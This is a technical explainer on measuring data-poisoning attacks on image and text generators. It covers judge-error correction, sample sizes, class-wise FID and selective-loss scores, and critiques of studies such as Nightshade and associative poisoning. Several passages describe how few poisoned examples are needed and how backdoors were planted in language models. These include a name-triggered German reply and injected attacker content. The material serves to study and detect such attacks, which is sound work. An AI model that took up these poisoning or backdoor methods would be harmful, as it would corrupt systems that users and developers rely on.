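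Sometimes the formula gives a negative share. In the example above, a raw share of 2% would give a corrected share of about −1%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applied the same correction to comments in scientific reviews, sets such results to zero. That is sensible, but a corrected value of zero means only that the judge found no more dogs than its usual false alarms would explain, so the model may still generate some.

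The values of $s$ and $t$ are themselves estimates from images that people have labelled. If $m_1$ of these show the class and $m_0$ do not, the variance of the corrected share is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{q(1-q)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{t(1-t)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{s(1-s)}{m_1}}{(s+t-1)^2}.$$

With 1,000 generated images and 100 labelled images of each kind, the 95% margin of error around the 10% figure is about 4.1 percentage points. If $s$ and $t$ were known exactly, it would be 2.3 points. Most of the extra uncertainty comes from $t$, because most of the images show no dog. It is therefore better to label more images without dogs, and with 1,000 of those the margin drops to 2.6 points. Lee and colleagues give a procedure for choosing how many images of each kind to label.

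The values of $s$ and $t$ can differ between models, even with the same judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a test on exam questions in which a judge was much better at marking one model's biology answers than another's. The quantity $s+t-1$ was 0.38 for the first model and 0.09 for the second. Applying the same correction to both could then give a confident but wrong answer about which model was better.

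Poisoning could easily make the judge's specificity differ between models. Suppose it is 97% on an unpoisoned model's failures, which are mostly blurry scenes, but 90% on the poisoned model's cats, because cats look more like dogs. If the judge labels 12% of the poisoned model's outputs as dogs, the true share is about 2%, but a correction that uses 97% for both models gives 10%. It is safest to label some outputs from each model by hand.

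### How many images, and how many models?

If a judge makes no errors and finds no dogs in $n$ independent images, the highest rate $p$ plausible at 95% confidence satisfies $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which gives $p$ close to $3/n$. Zero dogs in 1,000 images is therefore consistent with a rate of up to about 0.3%. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 images with no dogs, and 0.01% takes about 30,000. *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (2026) uses the same arithmetic to check for missing labels. An annotator examined 60 suspicious locations and found no missed objects, so the plausible rate of missed objects at such locations is at most 5%.

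If the images were independent, the 160 images per class in *TILDE* would give a margin of error of about 8 percentage points for a rate near 50%, compared with about 3 for 1,000 images. But eight images from one prompt usually resemble each other more than images from eight different prompts do. If $\rho$ is the correlation between results for the same prompt, using eight images per prompt multiplies the variance by $1+7\rho$. With $\rho = 0.3$, the 160 images carry about as much information as 52 independent ones, and the margin grows to nearly 14 points.

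One remedy is to estimate uncertainty by resampling whole groups. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* resamples papers, because comments about the same paper are related. An image experiment could resample prompts in the same way.

Generating more images from one trained model gives a more precise estimate of how that model behaves, but almost no information about what would happen if somebody trained it again. A second run would start from different random parameters and see the examples in a different order, and the attacker might have chosen other pictures to poison. Suppose five models trained with the same amount of poison have attack success rates of 40%, 55%, 60%, 70% and 85%. With a thousand images from each model, each figure has a margin of about 3 points. The average is 62%, but the margin for the average over possible training runs is about 21 points. Anyone who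 had trained only the last model would report 85% ± 2, which would be a badly wrong estimate for the attack in general.

Experimenters need several training runs to learn about the attack, ideally with different target classes. The computing time required makes this difficult. Each model that Shan and colleagues trained from scratch took eight days on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and those models were small by commercial standards.

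### Measures that do not count failures

The **CLIP alignment score** is the similarity between an image and its full prompt, usually multiplied by 100 and averaged over many images. It can detect a gradual decline in match that a yes-or-no label would miss, but it can also stay high when the class is missing if the image matches the rest of the prompt. *TILDE* gives results for two methods of erasing golf balls. The golf ball was missing from 30% of images after one method and 92% after the other, yet the CLIP scores were 32.9 and 31.7, presumably because the images still matched the rest of the scene. The score is therefore a better measure of whether the surroundings were preserved than of whether the class was.

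**FID for one class** compares generated dogs with real dogs. A standard image network turns each picture into a list of features, and the score compares the two sets' means, $\mu$, and covariance matrices, $\Sigma$:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right),$$

where $r$ stands for real and $g$ for generated. Replacement, poor drawing and lack of variety can all raise it, so it detects many kinds of damage without telling them apart. The same formula applied to all classes together ignores labels and can miss a swap between two of them, as the random-label experiments on CIFAR-10 showed. Small samples push FID upwards. With only a few hundred images in a class, a comparison is fair only if both models contribute the same number.

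**KL divergence** measures how badly one distribution, $Q$, accounts for samples from another, $P$. It is the average of $\log(p(x)/q(x))$ over samples from $P$, and is zero only when the two are identical. A GAN does not supply these densities, so Shah and Ghosh estimate the divergence from distances between samples:

$$\widehat{\text{KL}}(P\,\Vert\,Q) = \frac{d}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{\nu_k(x_i)}{r_k(x_i)} + \log\frac{m}{n-1}.$$

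There are $n$ samples from $P$ and $m$ from $Q$, each with $d$ features. For each sample $x_i$ from $P$, $r_k$ is the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other samples from $P$, and $\nu_k$ is the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the samples from $Q$. If $\nu_k$ is much larger than $r_k$, $Q$ rarely produces anything like $x_i$. Shah and Ghosh compute each image's features from the directions of its edges with a fixed formula, so that no trained network can bias the comparison.

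The estimator can show which class the poisoned output has moved away from and which it has moved towards. The divergence from the true target class to the output should rise, and the divergence from the replacement class should fall.

The absolute values need to be read with caution, however. Under the mixture rule, the first of these divergences cannot exceed $-\ln(1-\beta)$, because the poisoned distribution still contains the original one with weight $1-\beta$. At a β of 50%, the limit is 0.69, but Shah and Ghosh's estimate for handwritten characters was 38.4. Either the GAN had strayed far from the mixture, or the estimator greatly exaggerates differences when there are many features, or both. The ranking was not always reliable either. In their version without extra weight on the poison, the estimate was higher at a β of 9% (39.9) than at 23% (30.9).

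**Precision, recall and coverage** separate wrong pictures from missing variety. Draw a ball $B(r_j)$ around each of $N$ real dog pictures, in feature space, that just reaches its $k$-th nearest real neighbour. Draw a ball $B(x_i)$ around each of $n$ generated pictures in the same way, using generated neighbours. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}\Big[x_i \in \bigcup_j B(r_j)\Big], \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\mathbf{1}\Big[r_j \in \bigcup_i B(x_i)\Big],$$

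$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{some } x_i \in B(r_j)\big].$$

Precision is the share of generated pictures that resemble some real dog. Recall and coverage both measure how much of the variety among real dogs the model reproduces. Recall counts the real dogs that fall inside balls drawn around the generated pictures, each reaching to that picture's near neighbors. A generated picture far from the others therefore has a huge ball, which may include real dogs that the model cannot generate. Coverage is less sensitive to such outliers because its balls are drawn around the real pictures instead.

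If half the images a model generates for "dog" show cats, precision should fall to about 50%, but coverage may barely change, since the remaining dogs can still span most breeds. If the model generates only realistic poodles, precision stays high but coverage drops sharply.

The **classification accuracy score** measures how useful generated pictures are as training data. An experimenter generates labelled pictures of every class, trains a classifier on them, and reports its accuracy on real photographs of each class. A low score for dogs suggests that the generated pictures contain no dogs, or dogs that are badly drawn or too alike.

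This score is poor at detecting partial replacement. Suppose the model draws cats for 80% of dog prompts but always draws cats correctly when asked for them. With 1,000 pictures generated for each label, the classifier's training set contains 200 dogs, all labelled "dog", and 1,800 cats, of which 1,000 are labelled "cat". A good classifier can still learn both classes, so its score may be high despite an attack success rate of 80%. If the model draws cats for every dog prompt, the training set contains no dogs, and half of the cats are labelled "dog". The classifier's accuracy on real cats may then fall as well, even though the generator still draws cats correctly on request.

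### Counting classes without prompts

For a model that takes no prompts, the test compares the share of dogs in random samples from the poisoned model and from an unpoisoned one. The samples may have to be large. If dogs normally make up 10% of the output, about 430 images from each model give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 5%. Detecting the dilution described in the previous section, from 10% to 9.1%, would take about 16,000 images from each.

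Suppression is even harder to detect in rare classes. If a class normally makes up 0.1% of the output, 1,000 images from an unpoisoned model contain none of it 37% of the time. The judge's false alarms also far outnumber the genuine examples. With the sensitivity and specificity used earlier, the judge flags 3.09% of images if the class is intact and 3.00% if it has vanished. A practical solution is for people to check every flagged image, about 300 in a sample of 10,000, although the judge will still miss some genuine examples.

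The same problem arises in DNA, where a simple text search may be enough to detect the class. A particular six-letter motif occurs by chance in about a fifth of random sequences 1,000 letters long. A model that had lost all information about the motif would still produce it by chance, so the count has to be compared with this chance level as well as with the output of an unpoisoned model.

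## Which comparisons show that one class, and only that class, was lost?

To show that poisoning suppressed dogs and no other class, an experimenter needs the attack success rate for dogs, the results for other classes, and the results of a clean twin, which is a model trained in the same way without the poison. The attack success rate alone is not enough, because a model that fails on 60% of prompts for a dog may have failed on 40% of them before it was poisoned, and it may also fail on 60% of prompts for everything else.

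These comparisons fit into one number. Let $a_k$ be the share of prompts for class $k$ that produce class $k$, and let $C$ be the number of classes. The selective loss of the target class $t$ is then

$$S = \left(a_t^{\text{clean}} - a_t^{\text{poisoned}}\right) - \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{k \neq t}\left(a_k^{\text{clean}} - a_k^{\text{poisoned}}\right).$$

If the score for dogs falls by 50 percentage points and the scores for the other classes fall by 45 on average, the selective loss is only 5 points, even if the pictures of dogs look very bad. Studies should also report the fall in each class, because an average can obscure severe damage to one neighbouring class.

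Shah and Ghosh tried to show that mislabelled data can ruin one class while leaving the others intact. Their results illustrate how much the conclusion depends on the comparison.

### Fifty clients and one relabelled class

In Shah and Ghosh's federated learning experiments, 50 participants, called clients, jointly train a conditional GAN. The number of malicious clients varies from 0 to 50 in steps of five. Each malicious client relabels all its pictures of one class and leaves its other labels unchanged. It relabels 3s as 2s in FEMNIST (handwritten characters from many writers), 3s as 8s in MNIST, and cats as dogs in CIFAR-10. Shah and Ghosh chose these pairs because the two classes in each look alike.

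If a share $\alpha$ of the clients is malicious and each relabelled picture gets $r$ times the normal weight, the contamination share is

$$\beta = \frac{\alpha r\,\Pi_s}{\Pi_t + \alpha r\,\Pi_s},$$

where $\Pi_s$ and $\Pi_t$ are the shares of the replacement class and the target class in the original data. With classes of equal size, five malicious clients give a β of 0.091 at normal weight and 0.333 at fivefold weight. The table shows the FID scores at fivefold weight.

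| β | Malicious clients | FEMNIST, all classes | FEMNIST, target | MNIST, all classes | MNIST, target | CIFAR-10, all classes | CIFAR-10, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 28.4 | 31.7 | 9.1 | 10.3 | 52.6 | 58.4 |
| 0.333 | 5 | 28.6 | 47.2 | 9.2 | 18.6 | 52.9 | 84.1 |
| 0.500 | 10 | 28.8 | 56.1 | 9.3 | 23.0 | 53.4 | 98.7 |
| 0.667 | 20 | 29.1 | 64.8 | 9.5 | 27.4 | 54.1 | 113.5 |
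| 0.750 | 30 | 29.4 | 72.5 | 9.6 | 31.1 | 54.6 | 124.8 |
| 0.800 | 40 | 29.7 | 79.3 | 9.8 | 34.7 | 55.2 | 134.6 |
| 0.833 | 50 | 30.1 | 89.4 | 10.0 | 39.8 | 56.0 | 149.2 |

On CIFAR-10, the whole-model FID rises from 52.6 to 56.0 at the highest β, while the FID for dogs rises from 58.4 to 149.2. Someone who saw only the whole-model score could easily attribute the change to ordinary variation between training runs.

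The bottom row is a strange test of whether only one class was lost, because all 50 clients are malicious. No picture in the training data still has the label "cat", so prompts for cats should fail too. The row for ten malicious clients is fairer, since about four fifths of the cats keep their label. In that row, the FID for dogs is still 40 points above its starting value, while the whole-model FID has risen by less than one point.

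The only evidence that the other classes survived is a grid of generated FEMNIST characters, in which those classes look much the same at every level of poisoning. Shah and Ghosh do not score those classes separately, and they report no repeated training runs. Their results show that poisoning harmed the target class far more than the pooled output, but not that it harmed only the target class.

### Why a whole-model score barely moves

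Suppose a model generates the same number of images for each of ten class labels, but 80% of its "dog" images show cats. The pooled output then contains 18% cats and 2% dogs instead of 10% of each. The other eight classes are unchanged and the extra cats look realistic, so a score that ignores labels can detect only the change in proportions.

Shah and Ghosh attribute the small rise to dilution, because damage to one of $C$ classes shrinks by a factor of about $C$ when averaged over all of them. Whole-model FID would then rise about 10% as much as target-class FID on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and about 1.6% as much on FEMNIST, which has 62 classes. From the first row of the table to the last, the actual figures are 3.1%, 3.7% and 2.9%. They are similar on all three datasets, so the number of classes does not explain them well.

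Whole-model FID is a poor detector of the loss of one class, partly because it compares pooled pictures rather than averaging scores over classes. If the mean features of one class move by a distance $\delta$, the mean of the pooled pictures moves by $\delta/C$, where $C$ is the number of classes. FID squares this distance, so the part of the score that compares means shrinks by a factor of $C^2$, or 100 for ten classes. The part that compares covariances follows a different rule.

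Averaging class-wise scores divides a change in one class's score by exactly $C$, the number of classes. Chen and colleagues report such averages, which suit their experiments because they corrupted labels in every class. If an attack targeted only dogs, the rise of 90.8 in the dog score on CIFAR-10 would add only about 9 to the average, so it is better to report all ten scores.

Shah and Ghosh doubt that this would help a defender who does not know the target. They argue that the defender would have to monitor every ordered pair of classes (90 on CIFAR-10) and that noise would hide the signal. But the FID for dogs compares generated dogs with real dogs, so the defender can calculate it without knowing the replacement class. Ten scores would be enough for CIFAR-10 and 62 for FEMNIST.

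### The two lemmas and their limits

The paper also offers a theory of why the attack should be hard to notice. It starts from the mixture rule, with $P_s$ for the replacement class, $P_t$ for the true target class and $\tilde{P}_t$ for the poisoned mixture of the two. One lemma concerns the KL divergence from the replacement class to the poisoned target, which falls in proportion to β:

$$\text{KL}(P_s \Vert \tilde{P}_t) = \text{KL}(P_s \Vert P_t) - \beta\,\chi^2(P_s \Vert P_t) + O(\beta^2).$$

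The other concerns the divergence from the true target class, which rises only with the square of β:

$$\text{KL}(P_t \Vert \tilde{P}_t) = \frac{\beta^2}{2}\,\chi^2(P_s \Vert P_t) + O(\beta^3).$$

Here $\chi^2(P_s \Vert P_t) = \int P_s^2/P_t\,dx - 1$ measures how distinct the two classes are, and the $O$ terms are small when β is small.

The second formula has no term proportional to β because the poison multiplies the density of each picture by $1 + \beta(P_s/P_t - 1)$, and $P_s/P_t - 1$ averages to zero over real dogs. If an attacker halves β, the model's drift towards cats halves, but its measurable departure from real dogs falls to a quarter. Shah and Ghosh conclude that the damage occurs before the warning sign appears.

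The proof requires the ratio $P_s/P_t$ to be bounded, so every picture of a cat must also have some reasonable probability of being a picture of a dog. The less the classes overlap, the smaller β must be for the approximation to work. If they do not overlap at all, the divergence from the true target reaches its limit of $-\ln(1-\beta)$, which is close to β when β is small. This warning sign then grows in proportion to the damage, and the attacker loses the advantage. The theory therefore applies best to classes that are hard to tell apart.

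Most of the measurements lie far outside the range where the lemmas hold. The smallest β above zero is 0.091, and the fivefold-weight runs start at 0.333. On FEMNIST with normal weights, the estimated divergence from the true target jumps from 0.38 without poison to 39.87 at a β of 0.091, then drops to 22.97 at 0.167. Under quadratic growth, it would more than triple between those last two points. Quadratic growth doesn't fit the whole range either, because a quadratic curve through the estimate of 82.09 at a β of 0.5 would give about 3 at 0.091.

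The other divergence does not fall very linearly either. At normal weight it starts at 220.99 and is about 223 at the first two poisoned settings before it drops. At fivefold weight it falls by 38 between a β of 0 and 0.667, then by 74 between 0.667 and 0.833, so the last stretch is about eight times as steep.

On CIFAR-10, the increase in target-class FID is close to linear in β, not roughly quadratic as the paper describes it. The FID rises by 25.7, 40.3 and 55.1 at β of 0.333, 0.5 and 0.667. If the increase were proportional to β², the first value would imply a rise of about 103 at β of 0.667.

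At a β of 0.5, the FEMNIST divergence from the true target is 38.40 with fivefold weight and 82.09 with normal weight, although the paper says that runs with the same β give similar divergences whatever the weight. The divergence is more closely related to the number of malicious clients than to β. With 50 malicious clients the values are 79.82 and 82.09, and with 25 they are 41.11 and 39.89. Multiplying an example's weight by five may affect training less than the formula for β assumes.

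In every poisoned setting, the divergence from the true target on CIFAR-10 is between 1.36 and 1.47 times the FEMNIST value, and the two series mostly rise and fall together. Separate runs on colour photographs and handwritten characters would not normally share their random variation, and the paper does not explain why these do, so treating the datasets as independent confirmations would be unwise. The large rise in target-class FID is still plausible because it agrees with the GAN experiments on random label errors, but these data do not confirm the shape of the curves.

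### When every class count looks normal

Testing every class separately can still miss a loss. The associative poisoning attack by Mohus and colleagues exploits this by changing only which features appear together. For two yes-or-no features, let $P_{11}$ be the share of pictures with both, $P_{00}$ the share with neither, and $P_{10}$ and $P_{01}$ the shares with only one. The attack changes these to

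$$P_{00}+\varepsilon,\quad P_{01}-\varepsilon,\quad P_{10}-\varepsilon,\quad P_{11}+\varepsilon.$$

The total for each feature stays the same because every gain cancels a loss.

One worked example uses CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with labels for facial features. Men without high cheekbones make up 29% of the training pictures. The attack can remove all of them while men still make up 42% of the pictures and faces with high cheekbones 45%. If the target class is "men without high cheekbones", a count of men would not show that the class is missing.

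Mohus and colleagues poisoned the training data by replacing pictures with real ones they had held back from the same dataset. They trained a GAN on CelebA and on photographs from Recipe1M, a collection of recipes, and a diffusion model on CelebA only. Neither model took prompts. For each combination, they trained ten clean and ten poisoned models with different random seeds, then used classifiers to detect the features in the output.

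They measured association with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for unrelated features, 1 for features that always occur together and −1 for features that never do:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{P_{11} - pq}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}}.$$

Here $p$ is the share of all pictures with the first feature and $q$ is the share with the second, so $pq$ is the share that would have both if the features were independent.

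| Features | Model | MCC, clean | MCC, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open mouth, lipstick | GAN | 0.131 | 0.483 |
| High cheekbones, male | GAN | −0.135 | 0.440 |
| Open mouth, lipstick | Diffusion | 0.018 | 0.201 |
| High cheekbones, male | Diffusion | −0.063 | 0.161 |
| Olive oil, eggs | GAN | −0.143 | −0.117 |
| Vanilla extract, baking soda | GAN | 0.000 | 0.275 |

All six changes are statistically significant, although the change for olive oil and eggs is tiny. In another test on the GAN with the mouth and lipstick features, the shift became significant once the attacker controlled 10% of the data.

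The evidence that single features kept their frequencies is less convincing. None of the tests for these six attacks found a significant difference, but the models varied widely. Across one group of 20 GANs, clean and poisoned together, the share of faces with high cheekbones ranged from 5.8% to 50.6%. With that much variation, a shift must be about 16 percentage points for a comparison of ten clean and ten poisoned models to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so the tests could easily have missed a shift of ten points. The theory guarantees that the frequencies stay the same in the training data, but a generator may not reproduce them exactly.

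Mohus and colleagues also describe image quality as unaffected, but the poisoned GANs had significantly worse FID scores in both CelebA experiments and significantly better ones for vanilla and baking soda. Each score compares a model with its own training set, so the scores for the clean and poisoned models use different references. The amount of poison is also unclear, because the worked example replaces 70,170 training pictures, or 58%, but the held-back part of CelebA should contain only about 40,500.

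This casts little doubt on the main result that the pairings changed. Experimenters have to count combinations to detect such a change. The number of combinations grows quickly, so in practice they have to choose the ones that somebody might want to suppress.

### What else the poison changes

Adding poison to a dataset also makes it larger, so a poisoned model and its clean twin differ in more than the poison. If an attacker adds 1,000 pictures to 10,000 and both models make the same number of passes through their data, the poisoned model trains for 10% longer. If both train for the same number of steps, the poisoned model trains on each original picture about 9% less often. A third model, trained on the original data plus 1,000 harmless pictures, such as cats captioned "cat", can separate these effects from those of the poison.

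Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that even harmless examples can alter the result of fine-tuning a language model. They instructed a model to answer in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. When they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, 72% of the model's answers to prompts that mentioned Michael were in German.

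Their controls rule out the obvious explanations. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4% German. Prompts with other names stayed at 0%. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the contrast with the ordinary lists let the model learn that German went with the name rather than the task. This is a backdoor, not the loss of a class, but marked poison, such as the garbage-truck pictures with a square, could behave similarly. Testing poison without the surrounding clean data may badly underestimate its effect.

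Comparing the poisoned model with one trained on random label errors shows whether the harm comes from wrong labels in general or from their concentration on one class. In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, Peng and Jin (2025) trained diffusion models on CIFAR-10 and lengthened the training as they added label errors, so that each model received the same amount of correct supervision. With half the labels wrong, the share of pictures that matched their label fell from 94.1% to 40.6%, while the whole-model FID stayed fairly stable. The fall must therefore come from the wrong labels themselves rather than from a loss of correct supervision.

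For an attack on dogs, the random model's training data should contain as many wrong labels as the poisoned model's, spread over all classes. If the random model draws dogs as badly as the poisoned one, the attack is not really targeted. Another useful variant labels all the wrong pictures "dog" but takes them from many classes. This holds β constant and tests whether it matters that the attack used only pictures of cats.

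### A model that never saw the class

A model trained without any dogs shows how low the score for dogs can go with a particular judge, since any score it gets must come from the judge's mistakes or from chance. Research on unlearning often uses a retrained model of this kind as a reference.

Leonov, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Unlearning via Inverse Distillation*, removed cars and trucks from models trained on CIFAR-10. They generated 50,000 images without prompts and used a classifier to count the unwanted classes. Each class made up roughly a tenth of the original models' output, and between 0.39% and 1.25% after unlearning. They also retrained models without cars and trucks, but used them only to compare image quality and did not report how often the classifier found either class in their output. Without those rates, readers can't tell whether the 0.39% is trucks that the model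 still generates or other images that the classifier mislabeled.

The retrained model can also be used for direct comparison. *Designing to Forget* (2026) calculates the FID between images from an edited model and a reference model, over all classes. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) uses a retrained model to check how much of a class remains recoverable, because a model may easily learn a class it has never seen. Training a large text-to-image model from scratch just to obtain a reference is usually too expensive.

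Repeating the training also takes a lot of computing time. Each model by Mohus and colleagues took four to eight days on one graphics processor, so comparing ten clean models with ten poisoned ones took between 80 and 160 days of computing. But their cheekbone figures varied so widely that a single pair of models could have been badly misleading.

### Near classes and far classes

Spillover is damage to classes the poison did not target, and it tends to reach classes similar to the target first. Nightshade's poison, for example, also harms concepts related to its target. If the poison targets dogs and an experimenter compares them only with cars and boats, the damage can look more selective than it is.

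*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for this. Its 5,056 prompts combine 79 objects, in 11 groups, with sizes, colours and materials, as in "small red metallic chair", and each model generates four images per prompt. The test measures how close each prompt is to the target by the similarity of their CLIP text vectors and by the number of attributes that must change to turn one prompt into the other. The original and edited models used the same random seeds, so the images form matched pairs.

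All six erasure methods tested damaged classes that they should have preserved. The original model drew the requested content 92% of the time for prompts from these classes. The edited models did so between 53% and 67% of the time, as judged by CLIP, and the rate was lower for prompts closer to the target. These methods edit a finished model, so the figures are weak evidence of how far poison spreads, but the same test would work equally well on a poisoned model. Testing many classes produces false alarms. FEMNIST has 61 classes besides the target, so at a 5% significance level about three would appear damaged by chance.

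In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) report both success and spillover for language models. They fine-tuned 12 models on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples taught a model to mention something of the attacker's choice, such as Guatemala, whenever it did one task, such as writing a poem from a title. The success rate is the share of outputs on that task that contain the chosen content, and the spillover rate is the same share on 500 examples from 50 unrelated tasks. Class suppression removes content rather than inserting it, but its success and spillover can be paired in the same way.

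On the poem task, the average success rate was 38.8%, and 11 of the 12 models exceeded 70% in their worst case. Spillover averaged 0.47%, which matches the abstract's figure of below 0.5%, but Yi-1.5-9B averaged 0.74%, Mistral-7B 1.33% and Llama-3.1-8B 1.38%, and the highest single result was close to 6.6%. Models with higher success rates did not always have higher spillover. Qwen-3-8B had a success rate of 46.5% and spillover of 0.16%, while Mistral-7B had the lowest success rate, 25.9%, and the second-highest spillover.

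Sun and colleagues attribute all of the spillover to the poison because the models never mentioned the chosen content on unrelated tasks before fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on the 1,000 ordinary examples alone would have been a better baseline, since fine-tuning can change what a model writes about even without poison. This baseline matters even more for the poem task, because one of the chosen words was "birds", which plenty of poems contain.

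They also gave the poisoned models three standard tests of general ability. The scores differed from the original models' by 1.0 percentage point on average and 3.4 at most, so these tests, like a whole-model FID, barely detected the attack.

### A worked example

The figures below are invented. The original dataset has 1,000 pictures in each of ten classes. Attack A adds 1,000 cats captioned "dog", and attack B adds 1,000 pictures that disrupt training in general. The entries for dogs, cats, wolves and cars are the percentage of prompts that produce the requested class, averaged over five training runs. The standard deviation between runs is about 3 points.

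| Model (invented data) | Dog | Cat | Wolf | Car | Whole-model FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 94 | 93 | 92 | 97 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 extra cats, captioned "cat" | 93 | 94 | 92 | 97 | 5.1 |
| 1,000 extra pictures, random wrong captions | 85 | 85 | 84 | 88 | 5.2 |
| No dogs in the training data | 2 | 93 | 90 | 97 | 6.0 |
| Attack A | 46 | 90 | 84 | 97 | 5.4 |
| Attack B | 46 | 47 | 45 | 52 | 19.0 |

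Both attacks have a success rate of 54% on dogs. Under attack A, dogs fall by 48 points and the other three classes by about 4 on average, so the selective loss is about 44 points. Attack B damages the whole model. The other classes fall by 46 points on average, so the selective loss is 2 points.

Attack B is obvious from the whole-model FID, but attack A gives a lower FID than training without any dogs. Adding the extra cats with correct captions does no harm, so the larger dataset does not explain the effect of attack A. The same number of random wrong captions lowers the score for dogs by only 9 points, so most of the harm comes from concentrating the errors on one label.

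With five runs of each model, the margin of error for a difference between two averages is about 4.4 points. The fall of 3 points for cats under attack A could therefore be chance, while the fall of 8 points for wolves is probably real spillover. The model trained without dogs scores almost as well on wolves as the clean twin does, so the harm to wolves seems to come from the mislabelled cats rather than the loss of dogs. That model scores 2% on dogs, so the largest possible fall for dogs is 92 points, and attack A achieved about half of it.

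## How many poisoned images does it take to change what a text-to-image model draws?

The first experiments changed what a model drew with 500 to 1,000 plainly mislabelled images, or 50 to 200 specially altered ones. Shan and colleagues released this work, called Nightshade, in October 2023 and formally published it in 2024. At the time, models trained on hundreds of millions of images seemed too big to poison. Shan and colleagues estimated that an attacker would usually need to poison close to 20% of the training set.

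Shan and colleagues attacked four models, all of them old by now. One was a small latent diffusion model, which works on a compressed version of each picture, and they trained it from scratch on about a million captioned images. The other three (Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd) were already trained, and they trained these further on 100,000 more images with the poison mixed in. They targeted 121 objects and styles. CLIP and human raters judged the output as described earlier. An unpoisoned model fails up to 8% of the time, which is the baseline for every figure below.

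### Few pictures of any one thing

Shan and colleagues based the attack on what they call concept sparsity, meaning that even a huge dataset can contain few images of any one thing. They counted the concepts in the captions of a dataset of about 600 million images and found that over 92% of the concepts each appeared with fewer than 0.04% of the images. The number of poisoned images needed depends mainly on the number of clean images of the target, so the size of the whole dataset offers little protection.

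Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, found 213,000 images of Van Gogh's work in Stable Diffusion's training data. Although he is one of the most famous painters, that is less than 0.01% of the 2.3 billion images in the smaller of the two training sets they studied.

*How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* estimates how many pictures a model needs before it can imitate a particular face or art style. Training a series of models to measure this directly would have cost an estimated $10 million for a single concept. The paper instead uses hundreds of people and styles that already appeared in the training data at different frequencies. It examines 1,000 generated images of each to find the frequency at which they begin to resemble the real person or style. That threshold was between 200 and 600 pictures, depending on the model and on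 whether it was drawing faces or styles. The estimate is rough because the method assumes that one face is about as easy to learn as another. But if a few hundred pictures can teach a model a style, it is not so surprising that a few hundred consistently wrong ones can teach it a wrong meaning for a word.

### Mislabelled pictures against 2,260 clean ones

The simplest version of the attack uses dirty-label poison. The model trained from scratch had, on average, about 2,260 clean training images related to each target concept. The table compares the results with the mixture rule, under which the share of wrong pictures equals β. The third column adds a background failure rate of 8%.

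| Poisoned images | β, the rule's prediction | Prediction with 8% background failures | Success by CLIP | Success by human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 18% | 25% | 77% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 31% | 36% | 92% | 98% |

Here the rule is off by more than 50 points in both rows, compared with at most about 11 points for the digits, garbage trucks and binoculars.

The rule's predictions would be fairly close to the CLIP measurements if there were about 150 clean images instead of 2,260. It would then predict 77% at 500 poisoned images and 87% at 1,000. The model behaved as if a clean image counted for about a fifteenth as much as a poisoned one.

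Shan and colleagues attribute this to the poor quality of the clean data. Web captions are messy, and a picture whose caption mentions a dog may mostly show a sofa. The poisoned pictures all show the same thing clearly, so they push the model in a more consistent direction than the clean ones do.

Verma and colleagues found that a person or style appears in only about 60% of the web images whose captions name it. If this figure held for Nightshade's concepts, about 1,360 of the 2,260 clean pictures would show the target. With 500 poisoned images added, 49% of the pictures under that caption would be correct, and the rule would predict a failure rate of 51%, which closes about half of the gap.

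But the same arithmetic predicts that an unpoisoned model should fail 40% of the time, and actual unpoisoned models failed less than 8% of the time. So the model doesn't reproduce irrelevant pictures in proportion to their number. It seems to give less weight to pictures that have nothing in common except their caption. It doesn't do this with the poisoned pictures, which do have something else in common. Consistency therefore seems to matter as well as accuracy, which is a stronger version of what Shan and colleagues propose.

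Guidance makes the result harder to explain, if the experiment used it at an ordinary strength. Suppose the replacement class, cats, also has 2,260 clean pictures. Then only 18% of the cat pictures carry the caption "dog", while nearly all the dog pictures do. By the formula given earlier, a guidance weight of 5 would cut the odds of getting a cat from the prompt "dog" by a factor of almost 1,000, and a perfectly fitted model would hardly ever draw one. The network must be fitting the data quite badly, in a way that favours the poison.

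Part of the gap may also come from how the images are counted. The 2,260 images are related to the concept, but some may be captioned "puppy" or "kennel" instead of "dog" and so compete less directly with the poison. The figure is also an average over concepts. If half the concepts had 200 clean images and half had 4,320, the average would still be 2,260, but 500 poisoned images would give a β of 71% for the first half and 10% for the second, and the rule would predict 41% overall instead of 18%. A cleaner test would take a single concept, remove every clean picture that doesn't show it, and repeat the attack. If the explanation is right, the poison should become much weaker.

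### Altered pictures that look correctly captioned

Nightshade's main version uses clean-label poison, which is harder to spot. It uses the feature collision described earlier to target the network that compresses the images. The diffusion model trains on the compressed version, so it learns from something like a cat even though a person looking at the image still sees a dog.

Shan and colleagues also made the poison as consistent as possible. The captions focus on the target concept, and the altered pictures all resemble typical examples of one replacement class. With these changes, 50 images gave a success rate of 70–80%, and 200 gave over 84%. Poisoning with mislabelled pictures had taken ten times as many images to reach 77%.

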